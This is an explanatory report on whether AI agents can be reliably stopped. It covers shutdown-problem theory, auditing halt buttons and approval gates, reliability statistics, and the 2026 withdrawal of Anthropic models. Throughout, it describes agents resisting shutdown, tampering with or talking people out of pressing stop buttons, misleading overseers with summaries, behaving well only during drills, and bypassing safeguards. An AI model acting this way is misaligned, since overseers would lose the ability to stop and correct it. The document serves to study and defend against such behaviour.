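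Some indirect evidence supports drills. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Every participant received this feedback, so practice alone might explain the improvement. If alertness fades as quickly as the study suggests, an annual exercise will do little to maintain it. A company could instead plant a false invoice among the real ones every few days, which would also show how many its manager catches. Manual skill needs a different exercise, such as switching the agent off for a day each quarter and having the accounts staff pay suppliers themselves.

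## Will an AI system let itself be stopped?

Even if a clerk notices the trouble and presses the stop button in time, the agent still has to halt. Unlike an escalator, an AI agent that can edit files, start programs and send messages might be able to interfere with its stop button, and some researchers expect capable agents to have a reason to try.

### Why a goal can be a reason to keep running

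An AI system can have a reason to avoid being stopped without having anything like a fear of death. Suppose a company trains an agent to get as many bills as possible paid on time. A halted agent pays no bills, so an agent that picks whatever leads to the most paid bills will stay switched on if it can. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if ...". Almost any task goes better if the system doing it keeps running, so the argument applies to harmless goals as much as to dangerous ones.

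Resistance also takes knowledge and means. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. It has no information that people could shut it down and no way to prevent them, so its goal makes no difference to whether it stops. An agent with access to its own server is in a different position. (When Thornley writes that an agent "wants" or "prefers" something, this can mean simply that it acts as if it did.)

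Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have several goals, including doing what people ask. Staying on may help with one goal and conflict with another. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise generally prefer to keep running and still stop when asked.

That is a fair reply to the claim that every capable agent will resist being stopped. It is less useful to a company that needs to know whether its own agent will stop, because nobody can yet inspect a model and establish what its goals are or how much weight it gives each one. In tests, some models have interfered with their own shutdown, but Perez points out that artificial scenarios do not show how common this is in ordinary use.

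Some agents handle interruptions badly because they lack skill, not because they resist being stopped. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) examined web-browsing agents built on six strong models, with users who added to, revised or withdrew their requests partway through. Even capable agents often carried on with outdated assumptions. This can do the same harm as resistance, for example when an agent makes a payment that the user has cancelled.

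### The off-switch game

One proposed remedy is to leave the agent unsure of what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies this with a simple model. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is *U*. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it does not know *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

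Acting at once is worth E[*U*], the probability-weighted average of *U*. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when *U* is positive, so deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. That is never less than either alternative, because the human prevents the bad outcomes without losing any good ones.

Suppose the action is a payment worth +10 if the bill is genuine (probability 0.9) and −20 if it is fraudulent (probability 0.1).

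| The bill | Probability | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a human who never errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.9 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Fraudulent | 0.1 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 7 | 0 | 9 |

Deferring yields 2 more than acting, which is the average loss from fraud that the human prevents. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working.

This holds only if the human's decision carries information about the payment. If the switch stopped the robot at random half the time, regardless of the bill, waiting would be worth 3.5, and the robot would do better to disable the switch and pay.

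Real people's judgement falls somewhere between perfect and random. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the bill is genuine or fraudulent. Genuine bills then add 9 × (1 − *e*) to the average, and fraudulent ones that the human lets through subtract 2 × *e*, so deferring is worth 9 − 11*e*. Once *e* exceeds 2/11, or about 0.18, that value falls below 7, and the robot would do better, by its own calculation, to bypass the human.

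Evidence on human reviewers supports this worry, since Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the human in this example caught frauds at that rate, they would also have to block fewer than about 3% of genuine bills for deferring to be better than acting.

The more confident the robot is, the less human error it takes to remove its incentive to defer. If it puts the chance of fraud at 1% instead of 10%, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so the incentive disappears once the human errs about 2% of the time. A robot that is certain the bill is genuine will defer only to a human who never blocks a genuine bill. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

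An AI system is sometimes right to bypass a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident system could apply the same reasoning to a competent adult.

Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is more likely to wait but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. An invoice agent that was unsure about everything would send every bill to the manager, who would soon stop reading them.

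The model also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a related finding by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown. For example, an agent that has read a contract the manager has never seen might resist because it predicts that the manager will wrongly refuse a payment.

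The game's largest assumption is that the robot already aims at the human's good and regards the human as a guide to it. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), an agent that treats its goal as settled has no such reason to defer, and a possible override is only an obstacle to that goal. The game therefore shows what a well-built agent would do, but not how to build one.

### Learners that people interrupt

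An agent that learns by trial and error may also learn from being interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing for the trip. Outdoor trips therefore earn only 0.5 on average, and the shutdowns unintentionally teach the robot to stay indoors. A robot with more options might learn to disable its stop button.

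Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to have a robot learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Some learning methods already do this. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming the best available action will follow, so a forced stop does not distort the estimate. A similar method called Sarsa uses the action actually taken next, even if it was forced, and so learns to avoid situations where people intervene. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change to Sarsa corrects this.

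The guarantee holds only in the long run. The proof allows the button to fail some of the time early on so that the robot can explore enough, with the button's reliability rising towards 100%. That would be unacceptable for an emergency stop on a real machine. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether every kind of learner can easily be made safe this way. They give the example of policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly without first estimating the value of each action. Much of the reinforcement learning that companies use on language models is of this kind.

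### The price of indifference

Another idea is to build an agent that is indifferent to its shutdown button. Thornley proves three theorems that show why this is difficult. Under conditions that mostly look harmless, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. The second case is also a problem, because an invoice agent might make an absurd payment to make the clerk halt it. A safe agent would therefore need to have no preference either way.

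It is hard to design an agent that is useful but has no reason to interfere with its shutdown button. Thornley imagines an agent that looks for facts and can find from zero to five, in either a short run that ends in shutdown or a longer one. It is useful only if it prefers more facts to fewer. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long run, it must prefer four facts in a long run to three in a short one, because it prefers four facts to three. The agent can therefore be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to interfere with the button.

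Patience makes the problem worse. A useful agent should be willing to give up 50 facts now to find 101 at the next step. But Thornley shows that such an agent would also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101. A less patient agent would give up less to keep running, but it would also be worse at any task that takes time.

Developers could instead train the agent to avoid tampering with the button. Thornley doubts that this can give real assurance, because there are too many ways to tamper. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy, make a threat or talk people out of pressing it. Its aversion to tampering might also be too weak to outweigh a large enough opportunity. For example, if disobeying a stop carries a penalty of 1,000 points, a task worth 1,001 points outweighs it. Perez, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon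 (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that no ordinary scale of points can express the rule that disobedience is never allowed. The designer would have to rank the stop command above every other goal, however many points those goals are worth.

Thornley's most promising solution is an agent that cannot rank every pair of outcomes. It would prefer five facts to four in runs of the same length but have no preference between runs of different lengths, even when one yields many more facts. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues have trained agents to behave this way in small grid games where they collect coins. The agents collected nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, and showed little tendency to prolong the game.

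Thorstad considers the loss too great. If a short game yields 1 coin and a long one yields 100, an agent that picks each length half the time averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent always picks the long game and gets 100. The loss occurs only when the agent can affect how long it runs, so an invoice agent whose hours the company sets would lose little, but an agent that manages a long project and can choose when to finish could lose a lot.

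Thorstad also argues that the theorems leave out the request to stop. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on is dangerous, and an agent that gives weight to human wishes would take that into account. This weakens the claim that useful agents will resist even when disaster threatens. But the argument relies on the agent giving enough weight to human wishes, which developers can't yet verify.

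### A system that aims at its own shutdown

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the opposite approach, which others had also proposed. The system's main goal would be to get itself shut down, and useful work would be its second choice. Developers would put it in an inner enclosure fairly easy to escape, inside an outer one as strong as possible, with a shutdown button between the two. A system too weak to reach the button would do the work, while one strong enough to be worrying would escape the inner enclosure, press the button and stop. Conitzer compares this to a safety valve that opens when the pressure gets too high.

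For example, developers worried about a system gaining unrestricted internet access could set up a public web page that shuts the system down when it visits, and tell it the address. If the system's main goal is to be shut down, it could easily achieve that goal as soon as it gained unrestricted access.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that nobody would ever build a dangerous system this way, but it needs four strong assumptions:

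- Every dangerous ability comes with an easier way to reach the button.
- Abilities grow in small enough steps for developers to test a system that can reach the button but is not yet dangerous.
- That system really does press the button immediately.
- Developers then stop building stronger systems.

Each of these could fail. Developers may not think of every dangerous ability, and a new model may be much more capable than the last. Training might also produce a system that behaves correctly only while developers are evaluating it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that has learned to value the steps towards shutdown and so stays on to keep collecting reward for them. A system could also shut itself down in a disastrous way, such as Conitzer's example of blowing up the world.

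The assumption about developers is probably the weakest. A company whose expensive new model keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner enclosure and try again, especially if a competitor is close behind. Conitzer acknowledges this and offers the idea as something developers could add to other safety measures.

### Controls the system cannot alter

None of these designs can yet guarantee that a capable agent will stop. A stop must therefore rely on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or bypass, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends. The stop then does not depend on the agent's attitude to the button. Like MuZero, the agent has no means of interfering, although it may have much more information about the button than MuZero does.

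Revoking the invoice agent's credential, for example, reliably stops the agent only if it has no control over credentials. The agent should not be able to issue itself a new password, change the program that runs it or start a copy on another server. If it also writes software, it should not be able to edit the code for its own halt button.

Outside controls can also fail, as they did when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026. Training agents to accept shutdown is still worthwhile, because they will then try to get around those controls less often. But a company that relies on training alone cannot be sure that it can stop its agents.

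An agent that cannot tamper with the stop button may still influence the clerk who would press it. If the clerk sees only the agent's summary of the day's payments, a misleading summary can prevent a halt as effectively as a broken button. The clerk should therefore see the payments in the bank's records, which the agent cannot edit.

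## How can an outsider check that a stop or a gate works?

A company can truthfully claim that its AI agent has a halt button and still be unable to halt the agent. The button may revoke the wrong credential, or a software update may have disconnected it. Such a fault can go unnoticed until someone needs to stop the agent, so a customer, insurer or regulator has good reason to ask for a test.

### An audit in seven steps

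For the invoice agent, an auditor could proceed in this order:

1. List every route by which the agent could do harm. The bank connection is obvious, but the auditor also looks for web browsers, saved passwords, other agents that act on its messages, and payments already queued at the bank.
2. Name the person who can halt each route, and a deputy for nights and holidays.
3. Order a halt without warning the staff, at a time the auditor picks, such as a Sunday night.
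4. Time the halt until the system reaches a safe state. If someone presses the button after 40 seconds but needs another 25 minutes to cancel the queued payments, the result is nearly 26 minutes.
5. Search for anything still running, such as scheduled tasks, a second copy of the program, or a job that the agent had already handed to another agent.
6. Compare the agent's log with records it cannot edit, such as the bank statement. The log should also show who pressed the button and when.
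7. Test the restart. It should fail for anyone without authority, and rebooting the server should leave the agent off. After an authorised restart, the agent should not pay any bill twice.

The list of routes goes out of date quickly. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which could take actions. An agent that finds its own tools may gain a new route the day after the audit. The auditor should therefore build the list from the agent's credentials and network connections, which limit what any tool can reach, rather than from the tools that staff remember installing.

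A name beside each route is not enough either, because that person may be unable or unwilling to use it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, divides the capacity to intervene into authority, skill, willingness, awareness of the situation and, where several people share the job, coordination. A night clerk may have the password and the training but be unwilling to halt the agent for fear of being blamed for a false alarm. To check for this, the auditor can ask what happened to the last person who halted it.

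To test the £10,000 approval gate, the auditor submits four payments that the gate should refuse. One has no approval, another has a different account number from the one the manager approved, a third reuses an old approval, and a fourth arrives when every approver is off duty. Attempts to make the same payments through a web browser should also fail. The auditor can then trace one refused payment from the original instruction, through the gate, to the log. Surapani and colleagues carry out this exercise on paper for a hypothetical request.

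Unannounced halts disrupt honest work, so companies will want to limit them. Chemical plants partly avoid this problem by moving a shutdown valve only part of the way, which can reveal a stuck valve while the plant keeps running. An AI company could similarly halt one agent out of fifty. Plants still have to close the valve fully from time to time, because the partial test misses some faults.

### What the auditor needs

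The auditor needs a map of the agent's accounts and connections, a list of its credentials and who can revoke them, and the company's written definition of a safe state. The auditor also needs the duty rota and the contracts with the bank and the cloud host, to check whether anyone will answer an urgent request on a Sunday. Finally, the auditor should see every change to the software since the last test and the results of all earlier drills, including the failed ones.

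The company's documents show only how a stop or a gate is meant to work. To find out whether it does, the auditor needs permission to trigger the stop, a dummy supplier for test payments, private conversations with the clerks, and read-only access to the bank's and the cloud host's records. Without those records, the auditor has to trust the log kept by the system being tested.

Companies have a legitimate reason to be wary of disclosing a complete list of routes and the people who can halt them, because it would be very useful to a thief. The auditor could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises and leave them out of the published report, but a company should not be able to use secrecy to keep a route out of the test.

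### Failure on demand

A halt that works on the day of the audit may still fail when someone next needs it. Engineers call the chance of this the probability of failure on demand. Lundteigen and Rausand's university slides, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, also define it as the average share of the time between tests during which the device is out of action. The two definitions are equivalent if emergencies arrive at random moments.

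Hidden faults arise at a rate of *r* a year, and a test every *T* years finds and repairs them. The device works immediately after a test, and the chance that a fault has appeared *t* years later is about *rt*, while *rt* is small. That chance rises steadily from 0 to *rT* between tests, so its average is *rT*/2. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses the same formula.

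If a stop develops one fault a decade (*r* = 0.1 a year), the chance that it fails when needed is 5% with yearly tests and about 0.4% with monthly tests. A company can also add a second way to stop the payments, such as an arrangement for the bank to freeze the account. If the two channels fail independently, the chance that both are broken at time *t* is about (*rt*)², which averages (*rT*)²/3, or 0.3% with yearly tests. This is slightly higher than 5% of 5% (0.25%) because both channels are least reliable at the same time, just before the test.

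Real channels usually share some weaknesses. For example, the button and the bank's freeze page might both require the same staff login, so neither would work if the login service were down. A formula from the safety-engineering firm exida adds these shared faults separately. If a tenth of faults affect both channels, the result is 0.09²/3 + 0.01/2, or about 0.8%. Shared faults account for almost two-thirds of that, so a third channel that used the same login would barely help.

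| Arrangement, with 0.1 faults a year per channel | Chance of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| One channel, tested yearly | 5% |
| One channel, tested monthly | 0.4% |
| Two independent channels, both tested on the same day each year | 0.3% |
| The same, but a tenth of faults hit both channels | 0.8% |
| The same shared faults, but with the two yearly tests six months apart | 0.4% |

In the last row, each channel still has one test a year, but the two tests are six months apart. A shared fault therefore stays hidden for six months at most, provided that whoever finds it in one channel also checks the other. *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023), by the 61508 Association, an industry group named after the main standard for electronic safety systems, gives formulas for both simultaneous and staggered tests.

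Those formulas also allow for tests that miss some faults. Suppose a yearly test finds nine faults in ten, and the rest stay hidden until the company replaces the system after ten years. A single channel's chance of failure then rises from 5% to about 9.5%. A company that tests its halt button only on a practice copy, with a practice bank account, takes this risk because its tests can't find faults in the real bank connection.

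HSE restricts its formula to devices that are needed at most once a year and at most twice as often as they are tested. A button that clerks press every week falls outside those limits, although each successful press is also a kind of test.

Finding the fault rate is a bigger difficulty. Valve makers can estimate it from long experience of how valves wear out, but software usually breaks because someone changes it or something it depends on, rather than through wear. If a company updates its agent every week and each update has a 1% chance of disabling the halt, a yearly test would leave the halt broken about 22% of the time. Annual checks like those required of trading firms are far too infrequent for software that changes this often. The company should test the halt after every update, and it can automate most of that testing.

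### What a clean record proves

An auditor who doesn't know how often a stop or gate fails can use a run of successful tests to put an upper bound on its chance of failure. If that chance is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When all *n* tests succeed, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would produce such a run 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

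Thirty clean tests therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 10%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 clean tests, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. A halt that passes every monthly drill for a year could still fail more than one time in five. A single failure in *n* tests raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a company that dismisses one bad drill as "not a proper test" can make its record look much better than it is.

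The tests must also resemble real emergencies. Halting an idle agent 300 times on Monday mornings is weak evidence that a busy one would halt at the weekend. Automated tests can reach 300 quickly, but they leave out the clerk who has to notice the problem. No company will run 300 surprise drills with its staff, so the bound on the failure rate of the whole system, including its people, will stay loose.

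### Attackers and capable agents

All of these formulas apply only to random faults, and an attacker's choices are not random. If the halt covers nine routes out of ten, an attacker will look for the tenth, and the chance of failure is then close to 100% however many tests the other nine have passed. Two channels protect no better than one if the same stolen password disables both. A capable agent could also recognise a drill and behave well during it. The drills would then be unrepresentative, and 3/*n* would not apply to its behaviour at other times.

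For this kind of failure, the auditor needs skilled testers who know the design and try to defeat it. They report which methods worked and how much effort each one took. If three testers find nothing in two weeks, a successful attack probably takes more effort than that, but a government with a year to try may still manage it. Such testing can find problems even at a leading company. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported gaps in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own agents.

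### Missed stops and false alarms

A stop that works perfectly is still a poor safeguard if it triggers at the wrong times. Many stops depend on a monitor that estimates the probability that something has gone wrong, and someone has to set the threshold that triggers the stop. Lowering the threshold reduces missed stops but causes more false alarms.

The costs of the two errors determine the best threshold. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the extra loss when a necessary stop does not happen. If the chance of harm is *p*, halting costs (1 − *p*) × *F* on average and carrying on costs *p* × *M*, so halting is cheaper when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a false alarm costs £500 in delayed payments and a missed stop costs £49,500, the monitor should halt the agent whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1%. At that threshold, 99 halts in 100 would be unnecessary, but the rule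 would still keep the average cost as low as possible. Staff who do not know the reasoning may ignore the alarm, as pilots usually ignore the go-around rule.

The table shows made-up results for a monitor that checks 10,000 tasks, of which 10 are harmful.

| Threshold | Missed stops | False alarms | Total cost if *F* = £500 and *M* = £49,500 | If *F* = £5,000 and *M* = £49,500 | If *F* = £500 and *M* = £1 million |
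|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1,500 | £750,000 | £7,500,000 | £750,000 |
| Medium | 1 | 200 | £149,500 | £1,049,500 | £1,100,000 |
| High | 4 | 20 | £208,000 | £298,000 | £4,010,000 |

The same monitor should have a medium threshold in the first case, a high one where interruptions are expensive, and a low one where a missed stop is disastrous. An auditor should therefore ask what losses the company assumed for a false alarm and for a missed stop. The company bears most of the losses from false alarms, but its customers or strangers may suffer much of the harm from a missed stop. If it counts only its own losses, it will set the threshold too high.

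Adding a backup detector that can halt the agent on its own makes missed stops rarer but roughly doubles false alarms. If there are three detectors and the agent halts only when at least two signal a stop, one faulty detector cannot cause a false alarm. However, this arrangement is more likely to fail on demand. Using the earlier figures for independent channels with yearly tests, the chance is about 1%, compared with 0.3% when either of two detectors is enough.

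A threshold can't catch a problem that the monitor doesn't measure. As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, a kill switch that responds to specific events works only if people can anticipate those events and specify them in advance. For example, a rule against duplicate payments would not catch an agent that gradually starts to accept invoices with no matching order. Someone therefore also needs the authority to halt the agent on suspicion, even when no alarm has gone off.

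### Checklists and experiments

The person overseeing the system is the hardest part to audit. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it in a safe state. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance.

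An auditor can use a checklist with one item for each requirement. Langer and colleagues' examples include whether the overseer has had adequate training, knows about the tendency to trust AI too much, and has a stop button. Checklists are quick and cheap to use, but a ten-minute slideshow might satisfy the first two items, and the escalator at Davis station would have satisfied the third.

The alternative is an experiment in which overseers watch a system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers notice bad outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly. For the invoice agent, an auditor could hide 20 false invoices among a month's real ones. If the manager stopped 14, that would be 70%, but with only 20 false invoices the manager's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The auditor would also have to count the real invoices the manager blocked,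 since a manager who refused everything would catch all 20 false ones.

Langer and colleagues see several obstacles to experiments, which are expensive and need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction. A result from a hiring office may not apply to a self-driving car, where the overseer has to stay alert for hours. It is unclear whether a company should repeat the experiment after every update or change of staff. Sometimes there is also no agreed right answer. For example, before testing whether people catch unfair decisions by a hiring tool, the auditor has to choose between definitions of fairness that cannot all hold at once.

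One solution Langer and colleagues suggest is to start with a checklist and add an experiment if the results are unclear. That would save money, but a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. It can establish that oversight is bad if there is no stop button, but finding a button doesn't prove that oversight is good. If failing to stop a system could kill people, the system should go on to an experiment even if it passes the checklist. The auditor and the company should also agree on the pass mark before testing begins. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, a company can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

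### Standards still in draft

Standards bodies are trying to supply that missing detail. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), an international technical specification, covers how to observe a system's state, move it to another state and transfer control to a person or another outside agent. It includes separate functional and non-functional tests of control, and example forms for recording the results. It also covers the resources control uses and its side effects, which an audit should measure too. A draft companion, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), extends the specification to human control and monitoring.

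The European draft is closer to an audit plan. DIN, Germany's standards body, published its version for comment in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It has clauses on how quickly people must react, what to do when they cannot intervene in real time, and how to test for automation bias. It has separate requirements for disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and moving the system to a safe state. It also covers a gate already in the AI Act, which requires two competent people to separately verify any match from a remote biometric identification system, such as live facial recognition, before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for the police and border control. The draft has a clause on keeping those two reviewers independent of each other.

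Logging has its own draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), so an auditor will need both. To speed up AI standards, these two European standards bodies announced an exceptional measure in October 2025. It allows the standards to skip the usual formal vote if the public consultation goes well, and leaves the comments for the next version. The first edition could therefore contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. *Human oversight guideline* (2025), from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, offers practical recommendations until the European standards are ready.

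An outsider may also want to compare countries. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring national policies on 25 criteria, one of which covers override and shutdown. A country gets 1 if its policies mention no such mechanism, 3 if they define one for some critical situations, and 5 if they set out accessible, well-documented mechanisms for both override and shutdown in all relevant situations. With the default weights, this criterion makes up 1% of the total score, so a country could score highly overall without any rule on shutdown.

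The framework scores legal force separately. On that item, Prabhakar and colleagues would give the EU AI Act a 5 and Singapore's detailed but voluntary framework a 2. They have not yet applied the full method to any country's complete set of policies. They also score only what the policies provide on paper, so a country could get full marks for shutdown rules even if none of its shutdown buttons worked.

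One of their scoring rules would also be useful in a company audit. Evaluators who cannot find out whether a provision exists mark the item "not scorable" and report how much of the assessment they could complete. An auditor who was not allowed to halt the live payment system should record that route as untested rather than passed.

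## How often are harmful AI systems stopped, and what happened in 2026?

An audit can show whether a stop works when someone uses it, but not how often people stop AI systems that are doing harm. To find out, Perez examined the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses that a nonprofit compiles largely from news reports.

### Some 1,400 incidents

The May 2026 version of the database held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently answer the questions for the other 1,400. The models judged whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system (if anything did), and whether it could have been stopped. Perez fixed the questions before the models started, but set the rules for settling disagreements after seeing how the models differed on 200 incidents. Perez lodged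 those rules in a public registry before applying them to the full set.

After excluding 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, 1,213 remained. In 972 of those, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, companies or other private bodies decided to stop the system in 76 cases, government agencies ordered it stopped in 58, courts ordered it stopped in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut it off in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system, a "kill switch" in the strict sense, stopped it in the remaining 32.

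An action counted as a stop only if it interrupted the harm rather than just following it. This distinction is hard to apply. In 2016, a security robot at a shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. Perez does not count this case as a stop, although the mall withdrew its robots within days. But Perez does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian.

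Perez also examined why 972 incidents were not stopped. In 340, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In 506, the means to stop it existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to make someone use them. For example, US courts kept using COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, after researchers had documented its errors and racial skew, because no institution was responsible for suspending it. In the remaining 126, nobody had built the necessary technology. Perez found no incident that was impossible to stop even in principle, but this is a weak test because it counts stops that would have needed new inventions.

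What was missing depended heavily on the kind of harm and system involved. The table breaks down the same 632 incidents by harm and by system.

| | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **By system** | | | |
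| Not an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The row for agents is the most relevant to systems like the invoice agent, but it covers only 35 incidents. Perez counts self-driving cars and patrol robots as agents, and just six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents. Perez also did not plan this breakdown in advance.

The finding that authority is usually missing depends on a coding rule. Perez told both models to treat harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, reasoning that victims mainly lacked a right to have the material removed and a remedy that worked across borders. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If those 249 counted as technical gaps instead, authority would be missing in only 41% of the 632. Reclassifying all of them would be extreme, but the rule is debatable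 because, as Perez accepts, nobody can yet reliably screen such content before it spreads.

The 80% figure is more reliable. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, compared with 60% on whether a stop was possible. Perez settled most of the doubtful cases against the article's thesis, and settling them the other way would raise the share without a stop to about 86%. Still, two models can make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult incidents on which they had agreed and changed the answer in five.

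Agents were stopped more often (32%) than systems that assist a human decision (23%) or other AI (18%). People may be warier of autonomous machines, or the machines may be more dangerous, but the classification of autonomy was also among the least reliable. Perez found only two cases of a system resisting a stop. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept raising the same political topic in unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

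### What a list of harms leaves out

The 80% is not a probability of failure on demand. If a clerk halts an agent after one duplicate payment, no newspaper reports it and the database probably omits it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes criticism that reliance on the media limits what people can learn from the database.

Gates are even harder to study this way. MIT's charts of the database class only 2% of incidents as occurring before deployment, so a company's refusal to release a dangerous model will rarely appear. The charts also class about half of all incidents as intentional, and a better stop button does not help when the person running the system is the one doing harm.

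The database is also growing quickly. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that it gained 148 incidents from May through July 2026, a tenth as many as Perez's version contained. The two best-documented stops of 2026 happened too late for Perez's count, and neither was typical of the cases in it. In June a government stopped a model before anyone had shown that it had caused harm, and in July a company stopped an attack by software agents that another company was still testing.

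### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that might help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations, which used it to find software weaknesses before attackers did.

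According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The order took effect immediately and required Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available.

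The department did not publish the order or its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the order most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which control the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Under these rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had previously enforced export controls against access to an AI model.

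Rozenshtein finds this basis plausible but doubts that it covers every foreign user. People who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, and export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software online. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing rules fell short. The department could argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology because they would help someone carry out a cyberattack. But this argument would justify cutting off all foreigners only if Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to block those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

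Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. In his account, as reported by Rozenshtein, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, showed how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when the company refused. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product before safety. If this is accurate, officials tried a milder measure first and had good reason to hurry.

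Anthropic disputed both the evidence and the procedure. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that no developer can make its safeguards perfect, so nobody could release a new model if one narrow bypass justified a recall. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

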